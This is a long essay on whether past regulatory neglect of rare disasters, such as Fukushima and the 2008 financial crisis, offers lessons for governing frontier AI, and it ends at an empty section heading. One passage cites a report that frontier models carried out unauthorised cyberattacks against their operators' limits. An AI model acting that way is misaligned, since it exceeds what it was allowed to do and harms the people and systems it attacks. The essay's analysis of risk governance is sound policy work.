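# Where lessons from past regulatory neglect of rare disasters fail, and where they hold, for frontier AI

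## Rare disasters, regulators and frontier AI: the background

Governments have special regulators for nuclear power, offshore drilling, banking and aviation partly because each of these industries can, on rare occasions, produce an accident far larger than anything in its normal operation. The 2008 financial crisis, the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, the 2011 Fukushima meltdowns and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 were among the worst such accidents in recent decades, and all of them struck industries that already had regulators. Official inquiries later criticised those regulators for giving the danger too little attention. Writers on artificial intelligence argue that governments now deciding how to oversee the most capable AI models could repeat this mistake, while critics reply that AI differs too much from reactors or airliners for the history to be a reliable guide.

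### Tail risk

A tail risk is a harm that is unlikely in any one year but so large that it makes up most of the expected loss. The expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. The term "tail risk" comes from the thin end, or tail, of a probability curve, where the rare and extreme outcomes lie.

Suppose the world has 400 nuclear plants, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a severe accident in any year. Both figures are close to real ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency counted 415 reactors in operation in January 2026, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation as a safety goal. The chance that all 400 plants get through a year without a severe accident is 0.9999^400, or about 0.96, which leaves roughly a 4 per cent chance of at least one. Over four years, the chance of no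 severe accident is 0.9999^1,600, or about 0.85. An official who takes charge of nuclear safety for a four-year term therefore has about an 85 per cent chance of leaving office without having seen one.

Hypothetical costs show why this is a tail risk. If a severe accident costs $100 billion on average, the 400 plants together have an expected loss of about $4 billion a year from such accidents. If everyday mishaps cost $1 million per plant a year, they add $400 million. Severe accidents therefore account for ten times as much expected loss as everyday mishaps, yet in 96 years out of 100 the mishaps are the only losses.

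Now let the official do the job badly. The table varies the risk at each plant and keeps the number of plants at 400.

| Chance of a severe accident, per plant per year | Chance of at least one accident in a year | Chance of a four-year term without one | Average gap between accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 2% | 92% | 50 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 85% | 25 years |
| 1 in 5,000 | 8% | 73% | 12.5 years |
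| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 20% | 2.5 years |

If the official halves the inspection budget and the risk at every plant doubles as a result, the chance of a clean term falls only from 85 to 73 per cent. An outsider who initially thought the official equally likely to be careful or careless should, after four quiet years, put the chance that the official is careful at only about 54 per cent. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take some 75 quiet years, so neglect can look like success for longer than most careers last. The saving appears in the first year's accounts, but no accounts show the extra $4 billion of expected annual loss. The textbook *Nuclear Safety* has a similar calculation with older figures: a chance of core melt of about 1 in 20,000 reactor-years and a world total of roughly 500 reactors imply one core melt every 40 years on average.

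The arithmetic assumes the plants are independent, which is not quite true because one earthquake or shared design flaw can strike several at once. For the same average number of accidents, this clustering makes years without accidents more common and bad years worse. A more serious objection is that officials can judge their work by more than the number of disasters. They can also look at inspection findings, equipment failures and near misses, and whether they do so distinguishes neglect from bad luck.

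### Neglect and its neighbours

A regulator neglects a risk when it gives the risk much less attention than the evidence available at the time warrants. Whether a disaster happens does not settle whether the regulator neglected the risk. In the example above, a careful regulator still faces a 4 per cent chance of disaster every year, and a careless one will probably retire without having had a disaster.

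Ignorance is different because the evidence is missing. If nobody could have known of a danger, nobody neglected it, though an official who leaves a warning unread in the files cannot claim ignorance. The term "black swan" causes confusion here. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) recounts the three features Nassim Taleb gave it: nothing in the past convincingly points to the event, its impact is extreme, and people explain it afterwards as if it had been predictable. A tail risk need not be a surprise. A core melt, for example, has a published probability, and Taleb himself objected to calling the COVID-19 pandemic a black swan, according to a footnote in Kolt's article. Kolt applies the term to large-scale harms from AI, but researchers have already described many of those harms in print, and these are closer to tail risks of uncertain size than to black swans in Taleb's strict sense.

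Honest misjudgement, in which people weigh the evidence in good faith and get the answer wrong, is harder to tell from neglect. The core-melt figure in *Nuclear Safety* comes from the Rasmussen report, a 1970s American study of reactor accidents. It was higher than the figure planners had previously assumed, "rather implicitly" in the textbook's words. An assumption that nobody has worked out falls somewhere between misjudgement and neglect. After the report was published, a regulator who kept planning as though cores did not melt no longer had the excuse that nobody had worked out the risk.

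Considered acceptance means that someone has looked at the risk, judged it worth bearing and can give the reasons. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects limits of this sort from other industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. A regulator who sets such limits openly, on the evidence, has not neglected the risk, even if one thinks the limits too loose. If each of the 400 plants ran exactly at the NRC's goal, the world could expect a core-damaging accident every 25 years without anyone having neglected the risk.

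Several forces push capable people from accepting a risk to neglecting it. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, names three. The first is the "unavailability heuristic": people judge danger by the examples they can recall, and a disaster that has not happened supplies none. The second is "mass numbing", the failure of concern to grow in step with the number of victims. The third is "underdeterrence": the threat of lawsuits or punishment loses its force when the disaster would bankrupt the culprit or destroy the courts. Wiener concludes that the inability to learn from experience is the strongest reason to act in advance, ahead of uncertainty. The 400 plants illustrate this. Uncertainty about everyday mishaps shrinks quickly, because they happen every week and most are survivable. A regulator who waits for severe accidents to reveal the true risk will wait for decades and learn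 it only when a disaster happens.

### Frontier AI and the harms people fear from it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse data and do many other tasks. Koessler and colleagues point out that an official British definition once referred to "today's most advanced models" but later dropped "today's", so that the frontier shifts as models improve. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues instead tied the term to dangerous capabilities sufficient to cause severe harm. This keeps regulation close to its purpose, but they concede that somebody must then judge how dangerous a model is before knowing whether the rules cover it. The simpler definition, based on general capability, avoids this problem but includes models that may turn out to be harmless.

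People fear two kinds of catastrophic harm. In one, a person uses the model as a tool for a biological or cyber attack. In the other, the system itself acts outside human control. The evidence is uneven. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, published in November 2026, rates the evidence on cyberattacks and fraud as strong, with many incidents and rapid growth. On biology, it relies on a warning from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, that better performance at tasks such as pathogen design lowers the expertise an attacker needs. Kolt cites a chemical example in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to design toxic molecules instead, and in less than six hours it had designed the nerve agent VX and many other known chemical weapons. A design is still far from a weapon, since someone has to make the substance and deliver it.

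Koessler and colleagues described loss of control as the "more speculative" concern in 2024, but it has since become less speculative. In December 2026, AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* that frontier models had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Those incidents fall far short of an AI system that humans cannot stop, but they show systems acting against their operators' limits in practice.

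The state of the evidence alone does not make clear whether anyone is neglecting these risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 independent experts, uses the phrase "evidence dilemma" to describe policymakers' position: if they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to severe harm. A government that weighs both dangers and decides to wait may be mistaken without being neglectful. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that frontier AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Several did have capability thresholds, which specify what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards apply, and the researchers recommend relying mainly on these while risk estimates remain so poor. Still, a company that releases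 a model accepts some risk, whether or not it has put a figure on it. The researchers give the example of a 0.01 per cent increase in the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon.

### The lesson from history and five differences

People usually conclude from the historical cases that a field with many rules and officials can still neglect its worst case. Rules accumulate where failures are frequent, because those failures produce data and complaints. An agency can assign its whole staff to frequent failures, meet its targets and look vigilant from outside, while relying on an assumption about the rare disaster that nobody has checked in years. Kolt observes that conventional risk analysis adds to the problem by encouraging policymakers to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. The rules often change only after a disaster. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026)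 gives the example of American drug approval, which became mandatory only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. It also gives a partial counterexample from aviation, where industry leaders championed the 1926 federal law that introduced some certification.

Kolt applied the argument directly to AI, saying that legislators in Europe and the United States were writing rules mainly for immediate harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and largely leaving out large-scale ones. This criticism concerned proposals and is now partly out of date. According to Koessler and colleagues, the EU AI Act imposes stricter requirements on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, on the ground that such models pose systemic risk. Others have suggested specific remedies. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) would adapt the buffers, stress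 tests and coordinated responses that financial regulators built after 2008, because risks inside AI companies may build up together as they did inside banks. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses nuclear energy as its model, describing it as the most direct parallel in potential for catastrophe.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The review found that critics of such comparisons repeatedly argue that AI is progressing at unprecedented speed, that private industry dominates it whereas the state controlled early nuclear technology, and that governments share no view of its dangers comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima. Much of that literature concerns weapons and treaties, and only one of Hatz's four groups of studies deals with domestic safety regulation. Five differences matter most when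 applying lessons from regulators' neglect of rare disasters to AI.

- The hazard is new, so regulators have no past catastrophe of the same kind to study.
- The technology moves fast, which makes an audit before release "a moving target", in the phrase of *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).
- No regulator is established for frontier AI in the way that the NRC is for reactors; in the United States, according to AP, the leading companies have signed a voluntary accord and Congress has not agreed on what a law should contain.
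- The expertise sits in a few companies, whose own staff know the most capable models far better than any official does.
- The size of the risk is in dispute, and where nuclear engineers can argue over whether the figure is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000, AI researchers disagree about which catastrophes are possible at all.

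## When a lesson from one field holds in another

A difference between two fields matters only if it bears on the particular lesson being applied. A lesson here is a claim that under certain conditions a certain mechanism led regulators to neglect a danger, together with the advice people draw from it. Airliners and reactors are very different machines, yet engineers apply lessons about reporting near misses from one industry to the other. Any two cases differ in countless ways, so a list of differences between AI and nuclear power cannot by itself show that lessons from nuclear history don't apply to AI.

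### Which likenesses count

In an argument from analogy, two things are alike in known respects, one of them has some further feature, and so the other probably has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Thomas Reid. In 1785 he noted that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that several have moons and that all turn on an axis, and he concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they had inhabitants.

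In 1921, the economist John Maynard Keynes called the known likenesses between two cases the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of facts about one case that may or may not hold in the other, and the conclusion of an argument by analogy comes from these facts. If we compare nuclear reactors with frontier AI, the positive analogy includes their civilian and military uses, and the negative analogy includes AI's lack of an established regulator. Nobody knows yet whether AI's future regulators will neglect its rare disasters, so that question is part of the neutral analogy.

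Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, compared the two cases in a table in 1966. The rows show which features match, and the columns show how the features within each case produce one another. Hesse required the links within each case to be causal. Reid's argument was weak by that standard, since he could not say how having a moon helps a planet to support life. Hesse also rejected an analogy once an essential feature of the first case proved to be missing from the second. Physicists had developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a flowing fluid, but Hesse considered the comparison unacceptable once they learned that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved. The weakness of this rule is that whether a feature is essential depends on the conclusion being drawn.

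We also can't tell whether a lesson from one case holds in another by counting their similarities. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which has led some scientists to suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars resembles Antarctica more now than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But cold hinders life, so the added similarity makes life on present-day Mars less plausible.

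Paul Bartha's 2010 theory deals with both problems by starting from the conclusion. He first asks for a clear connection, in the known case, between the shared features and the feature one wants to predict. He then asks whether the same connection could hold in the new case. It cannot if there is a "critical disanalogy", meaning that the new case lacks something the connection needs.

British case law gives an example. In 1932 the House of Lords held that a drinks manufacturer owed a duty of care to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in her ginger beer. The judges reasoned that carelessness could foreseeably hurt her and that she had no chance to examine the product first. Judges later applied the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. They did not apply it to a defective crane that injured a workman, because he could have examined the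 crane and already knew of its defects. A lift is much more like a crane than a bottle of ginger beer, but the principle depended on whether the injured person had a chance to examine the product.

The psychologist Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. A lesson about reactors can therefore apply to language models even if the two have no parts in common. Only the relations on which the lesson depends, among the regulator, the company and the evidence, have to match.

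A strong correlation can sometimes justify applying a lesson from one field to another, even without a known causal mechanism. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin correctly predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning and laboratory electricity shared twelve other properties. He knew of no causal connection between those twelve and the thirteenth. But Franklin could test his prediction, and he ended his argument with "Let the experiment be made". A nuclear regulator cannot cause a meltdown to test an analogy, and officials in that position have a greater need for a known mechanism.

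The philosopher John Norton objects that no general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, because facts specific to the cases justify each inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can accept this and still use criteria, as long as one does not treat them as a universal logic. The questions below are criteria of this kind, and only facts about particular agencies can answer them.

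### Three questions and a dam inspectorate

The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May set out a method for comparing past cases with the present in *Thinking in Time*, a book based on their Harvard course on the use of history in government. According to The Good Men Project, an online magazine, they wanted to help policymakers use history better, since policymakers would draw on it regardless. *The use of history for business decision makers* (Silberzahn & Jones, 2011) summarises the method as taking a past case, listing its similarities to the present and its differences, working out what both imply, and then repeating the exercise with several other cases.

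The lists force people to write down the differences they would rather ignore, but they do not show which ones count. Bartha's conditions help with that. There is a further difficulty with disasters, which is that the historian knows how the story ended and the officials did not. Three questions follow for any difference between a past case and a present one:

- Was the difference real before the accident, or does it appear only in hindsight?
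- Does the lesson's mechanism depend on it?
- Does it weaken, strengthen or reverse the lesson?

A difference on which the mechanism depends is a disanalogy. Other differences may be large and interesting, but they leave the lesson alone.

An invented example shows how the questions work. Northland has 200 dams and ten inspectors, who together work 2,000 days a year. A routine visit takes two days. A flood review takes 40, because an engineer must recalculate the largest flood that the dam has to survive and check that the spillway, the channel that carries excess water past the dam, is big enough. The minister sets a target of 1,000 visits a year. That takes all 2,000 days, so nobody does flood reviews, and every dam relies on calculations from 1965. Fifty years later a river pours over the top of an earth dam, washes it away and kills hundreds of people. The inquiry finds that rainfall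 records had contradicted the old calculation for two decades. It concludes that the target for visits had crowded out the slow work of checking that dams could survive the worst floods, and it advises the minister to reserve days for flood reviews.

Officials in neighbouring Southland, whose inspectorate is the same size, wonder whether this applies to them. They first point out that Northland's spillway was too small, whereas their own are adequate. But on the day before the flood, Northland's files also listed its spillway as adequate. Southland can claim the difference only if it has redone its own calculations; otherwise it would repeat Northland's mistake. It helps to describe the past case using only what officials could have known on the day before the accident.

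They next point out that Southland's dams are concrete. The lesson about neglect still holds, because the neglect came from the way the minister counted work, and a visit to a concrete dam counts the same as a visit to an earth one. The difference in material was plain before the accident, and it does matter to the damage, since concrete generally withstands overflowing water better than earth does.

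Suppose instead that Southland's minister has never set a target for visits. The mechanism behind Northland's neglect is then missing, so Northland's experience gives no particular reason to expect neglect in Southland. Southland's officials might still skip flood reviews, for example to save money.

Or suppose that Southland has the same target and that landowners are clearing the forests above its dams, so rain runs off faster and flood calculations go out of date in ten years instead of thirty. This difference strengthens the lesson, because the mechanism depends on old calculations becoming wrong while nobody looks at them.

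For the lesson to reverse, the two places must differ in a less obvious way. Suppose Southland's reservoirs lie away from any river and are filled by pumps, so no flood can reach them. The worst danger there is water seeping through an embankment, which first shows as a damp patch that an inspector can see. If Southland followed the inquiry's advice and moved 400 days a year into ten flood reviews, it would give up 200 of the visits that catch its worst danger, so the remedy that cured neglect in Northland would cause it in Southland.

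All these answers assume that the inquiry identified the right mechanism. If dam owners had lobbied the ministry to leave the old calculations alone, the absence of a target in Southland would not be reassuring, and the question would be how much influence its dam owners have. One accident can also support several lessons, and the same difference between two cases may invalidate one lesson without affecting another.

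### The argument over the nuclear comparison

Scholars of AI governance have argued most about the nuclear analogy. For the review of 43 works introduced earlier, Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language texts on AI that used nuclear terms, then followed up their reference lists. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear field, and left out those that barely engaged with a nuclear case or made no recommendation for AI. These criteria favour authors who already find the comparison useful, because a sceptic who dismisses it in a few pages would probably not qualify. Even so, the works she kept list many differences between nuclear technology and AI. Besides speed, private ownership and the lack of agreement about the danger, they mention that AI is software rather than material, would be hard for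 inspectors to monitor, and has uses across the whole economy.

Hatz argues that such differences do not necessarily make the comparison less useful, because scholars often use it in ways that do not require close similarity. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, or cite the 1940s plans for international control of atomic energy to show that governments once took radical proposals seriously. They also draw cautionary lessons. Ord, for example, found that Soviet spies had defeated the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He therefore argued that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they achieve powerful AI, because ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind.

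She is right that a cautionary lesson can hold between fields that are not similar overall. A warning that a policy could fail claims less than a promise that it will work, so it needs less support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that calling a conclusion plausible can mean either that it has a certain probability or that there is enough reason to look into it. Most cautionary lessons are plausible in the second sense. But the mechanism behind the lesson must still operate in both fields. Ord's warning, for example, needs AI secrets to leak about as easily as bomb secrets did. If they leak more easily, the warning is stronger, and if companies could really keep them, it would lose most of its force.

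Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that the nuclear comparison fails for AI. They describe the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. For nuclear technology, that is plutonium and enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent in AI is advanced chips. A few firms dominate their production, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers to China, and Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to catch up in time. Developers can also copy technical knowledge indefinitely and make up for weaker chips with better algorithms. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, and its military value rises gradually with performance, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's strategic position.

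This is a strong argument against a nuclear-style cartel for AI because it identifies the mechanism such a cartel relies on and shows what AI lacks. Supporters of chip controls can reply that even leaky controls cause delay, which Horowitz and Kahn largely accept. Their argument applies much less to domestic safety regulators. The Northland story doesn't depend on a scarce material, and a reactor inspectorate could neglect its worst case whether uranium was rare or common. Horowitz and Kahn still use history as a guide, but they prefer other models, including the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, and would work through existing institutions. The breadth of AI's uses does matter for neglect, though, because if each existing agency oversees the AI in its own sector, no agency may be responsible for a disaster that belongs to no sector.

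The differences that critics cite between nuclear technology and AI may also look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. The historian Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the prospects of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to the founders of the nuclear order as the future of AI looks to policymakers now. Several of the founders thought they could not stop the weapons from spreading. She considers it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to act, and notes that setting up an international authority took more than a decade after the war. Most proliferation crises were disputes over where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay, which the technology itself did not settle.

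Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, recalls President Kennedy's prediction that by the 1970s 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons. Only ten states have ever built them, and South Africa later gave them up. The contrast between controllable nuclear technology and uncontrollable AI therefore comes partly from hindsight. But bomb material was physically scarce throughout, and that remains a real difference between nuclear weapons and AI.

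Vermeer compares four technologies, which comes closer to Neustadt and May's advice to use several cases. He characterises them as follows.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
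| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Some of these entries apply only to a particular period. Vermeer explains that the Internet posed no overt threat to human safety at first and that such concerns arose much later. He also says his entries for genetic engineering describe the 1970s. Dating the entries is good practice because it records how things looked to decision-makers at the time.

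He concludes that if AI turns out to be dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, elements of nuclear governance may suit it. If it poses minimal risks, the Internet is the better model. If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, he looks to genetic engineering, where scientists halted certain recombinant DNA experiments before any accident had happened. He uses encryption as a warning against heavy-handed control. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for security reasons. This encouraged standards that allowed weak encryption, and researchers were still linking newly found vulnerabilities to it in 2023. People who study only neglect will miss cases like this, where officials took a danger seriously but their remedy caused harm.

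### What a list of disasters leaves out

Vermeer chose his technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. People who collect cases of regulatory neglect choose in a similar way, and their famous cases are disasters. Governments appoint commissions when a dam collapses, but not when a dam survives a flood because an inspector insisted on a wider spillway ten years earlier. Selection bias is the error of generalising from cases that were noticed because of how they turned out.

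The effect on estimates of neglect can be enormous. Suppose that inquiries blame neglect for nine disasters out of ten. It is tempting to conclude that most regulators are neglectful, but that depends on how much more dangerous neglect is than care. Let *s* be the share of disasters that happen under careless regulators, and let careless regulators run *r* times the risk of careful ones, with everything else equal. The share of all regulators who are careless is then

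*s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)).

When *s* is 0.9, meaning nine inquiries in ten find neglect, the overall rate of neglect is 82 per cent if carelessness doubles the risk, 47 per cent if it multiplies the risk by ten, and 8 per cent if it multiplies the risk by a hundred. Neglect could therefore be the norm, or it could be rare but very dangerous. The calculation also assumes that inquiries judge correctly. They probably find neglect too often, because warnings in the files look much clearer after the disaster.

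A list of failures can still show that a mechanism exists. One well-documented case like Northland proves that a target for visits can crowd out flood reviews. It cannot show how often this happens, or even that the target was decisive, since other inspectorates may have had the same target and done their reviews anyway. Finding out would require studying inspectorates that had no disaster. Because careless officials usually have clean records too, a researcher would have to check the work directly, for example by finding the date of each dam's last flood review. Cases in which governments acted early, such as the ozone treaty, also help as comparisons, although they too are famous. Hatz reports that scholars who use nuclear history similarly caution that it offers no direct counterfactuals, that it supplies a single case, and that the surviving record may be biased.

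In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) complained that researchers had mostly picked case studies for advanced AI by intuition. They tried to choose cases more systematically by searching across US federal agencies, using six variables that seemed relevant to an AI regulator. They measured how intensively an agency regulates by counting words such as "shall" and "must" in its part of the Code of Federal Regulations, expertise by the share of staff with doctorates, and enforcement by fines against the largest companies. They measured attention to risk assessment, uncertainty and tail risk by counting relevant terms in the regulations.

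The Environmental Protection Agency ranked first, with a combined score almost twice that of the second-placed Federal Reserve. Several other financial regulators scored highly, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was in the 98th percentile. The office that oversees commercial space launches also ranked near the top, although the researchers knew of no earlier case study of it for AI. The ranking is a guide to cases worth studying, and the researchers warn against using it to judge which agencies regulate well. Three of the five experts they interviewed pointed out that words in the code are not necessarily a good indicator of what an agency does day to day.

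The measure of tail risk failed. The researchers listed terms such as "black swan", "catastrophic risk" and "low probability high consequence", and asked specialists in regulation whether each one captured the idea. The specialists agreed on fewer than half. On a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, the tail-risk terms scored −0.02 and the risk-assessment terms scored 0.86. The researchers judged the variable no better than chance and discarded its results.

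The discarded variable was the one most relevant to neglect. If specialists cannot agree on which words refer to rare disasters, a count of those words cannot show which agencies pay attention to such disasters. The remaining scores are a poor substitute. The Federal Reserve, for instance, ranks at the top for risk assessment, and its highest-scoring regulation is a bank capital rule it adopted after the 2008 crisis.

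## Recognised hazards and new ones

People who doubt that the history of regulatory neglect applies to AI often start with a difference in the hazards. Reactor cores had melted before Fukushima, oil wells had blown out before Deepwater Horizon, and banks had collapsed in waves for centuries before 2008. Regulators in those industries had records of these hazards, and inquiries later criticised them for failing to act on that evidence. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so on this view AI regulators have no such record to ignore, and advice to take recorded warnings seriously does not apply to them.

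The objection assumes that a precedent makes officials act, but the histories of Fukushima and genetic engineering give reason to doubt this. It also assumes that AI's worst dangers have no precedent, and whether that is true depends on what counts as a new hazard.

### Three grades of novelty

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have already happened. They argue that frontier AI differs from most regulated fields because many of its possible harms belong to the unimagined group. Their division suits an analyst who is listing events. A regulator also needs to know whether a familiar harm could arrive from an unfamiliar source, so three grades of novelty are more useful here:

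- **Unknown in kind:** nobody has described the danger well enough for anyone to look for it.
- **Known in theory:** people have described how the harm would come about, but no event of that kind has happened.
- **Old danger, new cause:** the harm has happened before, but something new could now bring it about.

The refrigerant gases known as CFCs show how an unknown hazard can become a recognised one. Manufacturers began selling them around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants, and for four decades nobody suspected that they could harm the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. Officials who ignored CFCs in 1960 were unaware of the danger,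 but those who ignored them in 1980 were neglecting it, even though nobody had yet seen the damage.

An old danger with a new cause is usually the easiest to handle. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of a new drug that might harm the liver. Doctors already know what liver damage looks like and have tests for it, so the main thing left to find out is how often this drug causes it.

### Fukushima: a danger on record

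When the Tokyo Electric Power Company, TEPCO, built the Fukushima Daiichi plant in the late 1960s, it chose a ridge about 30 metres above the sea and cut it down to 10 metres. The lower site made it easier to bring in equipment and pump seawater, and it put the reactors closer to bedrock. TEPCO originally planned for a tsunami of 3.122 metres, a height measured near the site after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, remark that giving the figure to the nearest millimetre created a false sense of accuracy. Most of the emergency diesel generators stood in basements. A reactor needs cooling for months after it shuts down, so a flood that knocked out the generators could lead to a meltdown.

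That coast had a long record of large tsunamis. Chroniclers had described one that struck near Sendai, north of the plant, in 869. Synolakis and Kânoğlu found it in a 1974 catalogue of Pacific tsunamis, which cited 19 earlier studies and estimated the earthquake's magnitude at about 8.6. Yet after the accident, people repeatedly argued that nobody had documented this tsunami until 2001. A more recent warning came from India in 2004, when the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded the pump house of a nuclear plant at Kalpakkam and operators shut the reactor down safely.

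In July 2002 the Japanese government's earthquake research headquarters published an assessment of the Japan Trench, the undersea plate boundary off the country's north-east coast. The headquarters estimated a chance of about 20 per cent that a large tsunami-producing earthquake would occur somewhere along the trench within 30 years. It warned that one could occur anywhere in the zone, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded.

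A 20 per cent chance in 30 years is about 1 in 135 a year. Even if only one in ten of these earthquakes were close enough to flood the plant, the chance of a flood would have been about 1 in 1,350 a year, more than seven times the NRC's 1-in-10,000 goal for core damage. A flood does not always damage a core, but from 2006 TEPCO and its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), knew that water reaching the site could cut off all of the plant's electricity.

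TEPCO used another method, also published in 2002, by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The society divided the sea off eastern Japan into eight segments and gave each a maximum earthquake based on a historical event there. Its report did not discuss what to do where there was no known source nearby. Using this method and assuming earthquakes of about magnitude 7.5, TEPCO calculated a tsunami height of 5.7 metres, well below the reactor buildings.

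In 2006 NISA told the power companies to check their existing plants against a new safety guide, which required them to allow for even extremely rare tsunamis. TEPCO asked an affiliated company to work out what the 2002 assessment implied for Fukushima Daiichi. The affiliate modelled the earthquake behind the great tsunami of 1896 as if it had occurred off Fukushima, and varied the conditions. According to the facts in the Supreme Court of Japan's *Case seeking restoration, etc* (2022), it reported in about April 2008 that the wave could reach 15.707 metres at the south-east of the site and leave water about 2.6 metres deep beside one of the reactor buildings.

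TEPCO looked into defences against such a wave, but in July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of its nuclear division, decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the matter further. *Staff Perceptions of Tsunami Risk on the Fukushima Coast* (Okuyama, 2024) used court records to reconstruct what people at the company thought in 2008 and 2009. The lower their rank, the more worried they were.

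The company also calculated that a tsunami like the one in 869 would produce waves of 8.7 to 9.2 metres. These would have stayed below the reactor buildings but swamped the seawater pumps, which stood at 4 metres. TEPCO said it first needed to look for sand and mud left by the old tsunami, and it found little. Synolakis and Kânoğlu cite a seismologist on the investigation committee who thought this unsurprising, since a high cliff had stood on that spot until TEPCO removed it to build the plant.

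### What the regulator did

NISA heard about the tsunami danger from researchers and from TEPCO itself. According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, the researcher Kenji Satake explained his work on the tsunami of 869 to the agency in February 2009. That June, the tsunami expert Yukinobu Okamura demanded that a government panel explain why it had not considered the 869 tsunami. TEPCO's full safety check was due the same month, but the company postponed it on its own to January 2016. NISA knew the check was unfinished and did not make TEPCO complete it. On 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake, TEPCO gave NISA its newer tsunami estimates at a meeting that lasted well under an hour.

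After the accident, Japan's parliament set up an independent investigation commission, NAIIC, which concluded that the disaster was "manmade". It found that NISA had accepted the civil engineers' method without examining it, although power companies had improperly helped to draw it up. NISA had also told the companies that they need not plan for a long loss of power because it was unlikely, and had then asked them to write the justification. Companies could decide for themselves how to prepare for severe accidents. Their plans covered staff mistakes but left out earthquakes and tsunamis, although both are common in Japan.

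NAIIC suspected that the earthquake had damaged Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived, but it could not inspect the equipment and asked others to investigate further. The evidence of neglect does not depend on this point. *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, from the government's separate Investigation Committee, also found that TEPCO and NISA had not prepared enough for tsunamis and severe accidents.

TEPCO's defence relied on the claim that the danger was new. *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that after the accident the company said its 2008 calculation had assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". The model for the stretch of trench off Fukushima was hypothetical because no large tsunami was known to have started there. But large tsunamis had been a danger on Japan's north-east coast for centuries.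 TEPCO defined the danger narrowly, as a tsunami from that one stretch of trench, and treated the missing precedent as a reason to wait.

Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. The civil engineers' method made this habit a procedure by treating the worst past event in a segment as the worst that a plant had to survive. TEPCO did learn from the past, but it used too small a part of the record.

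### Neighbours and courts

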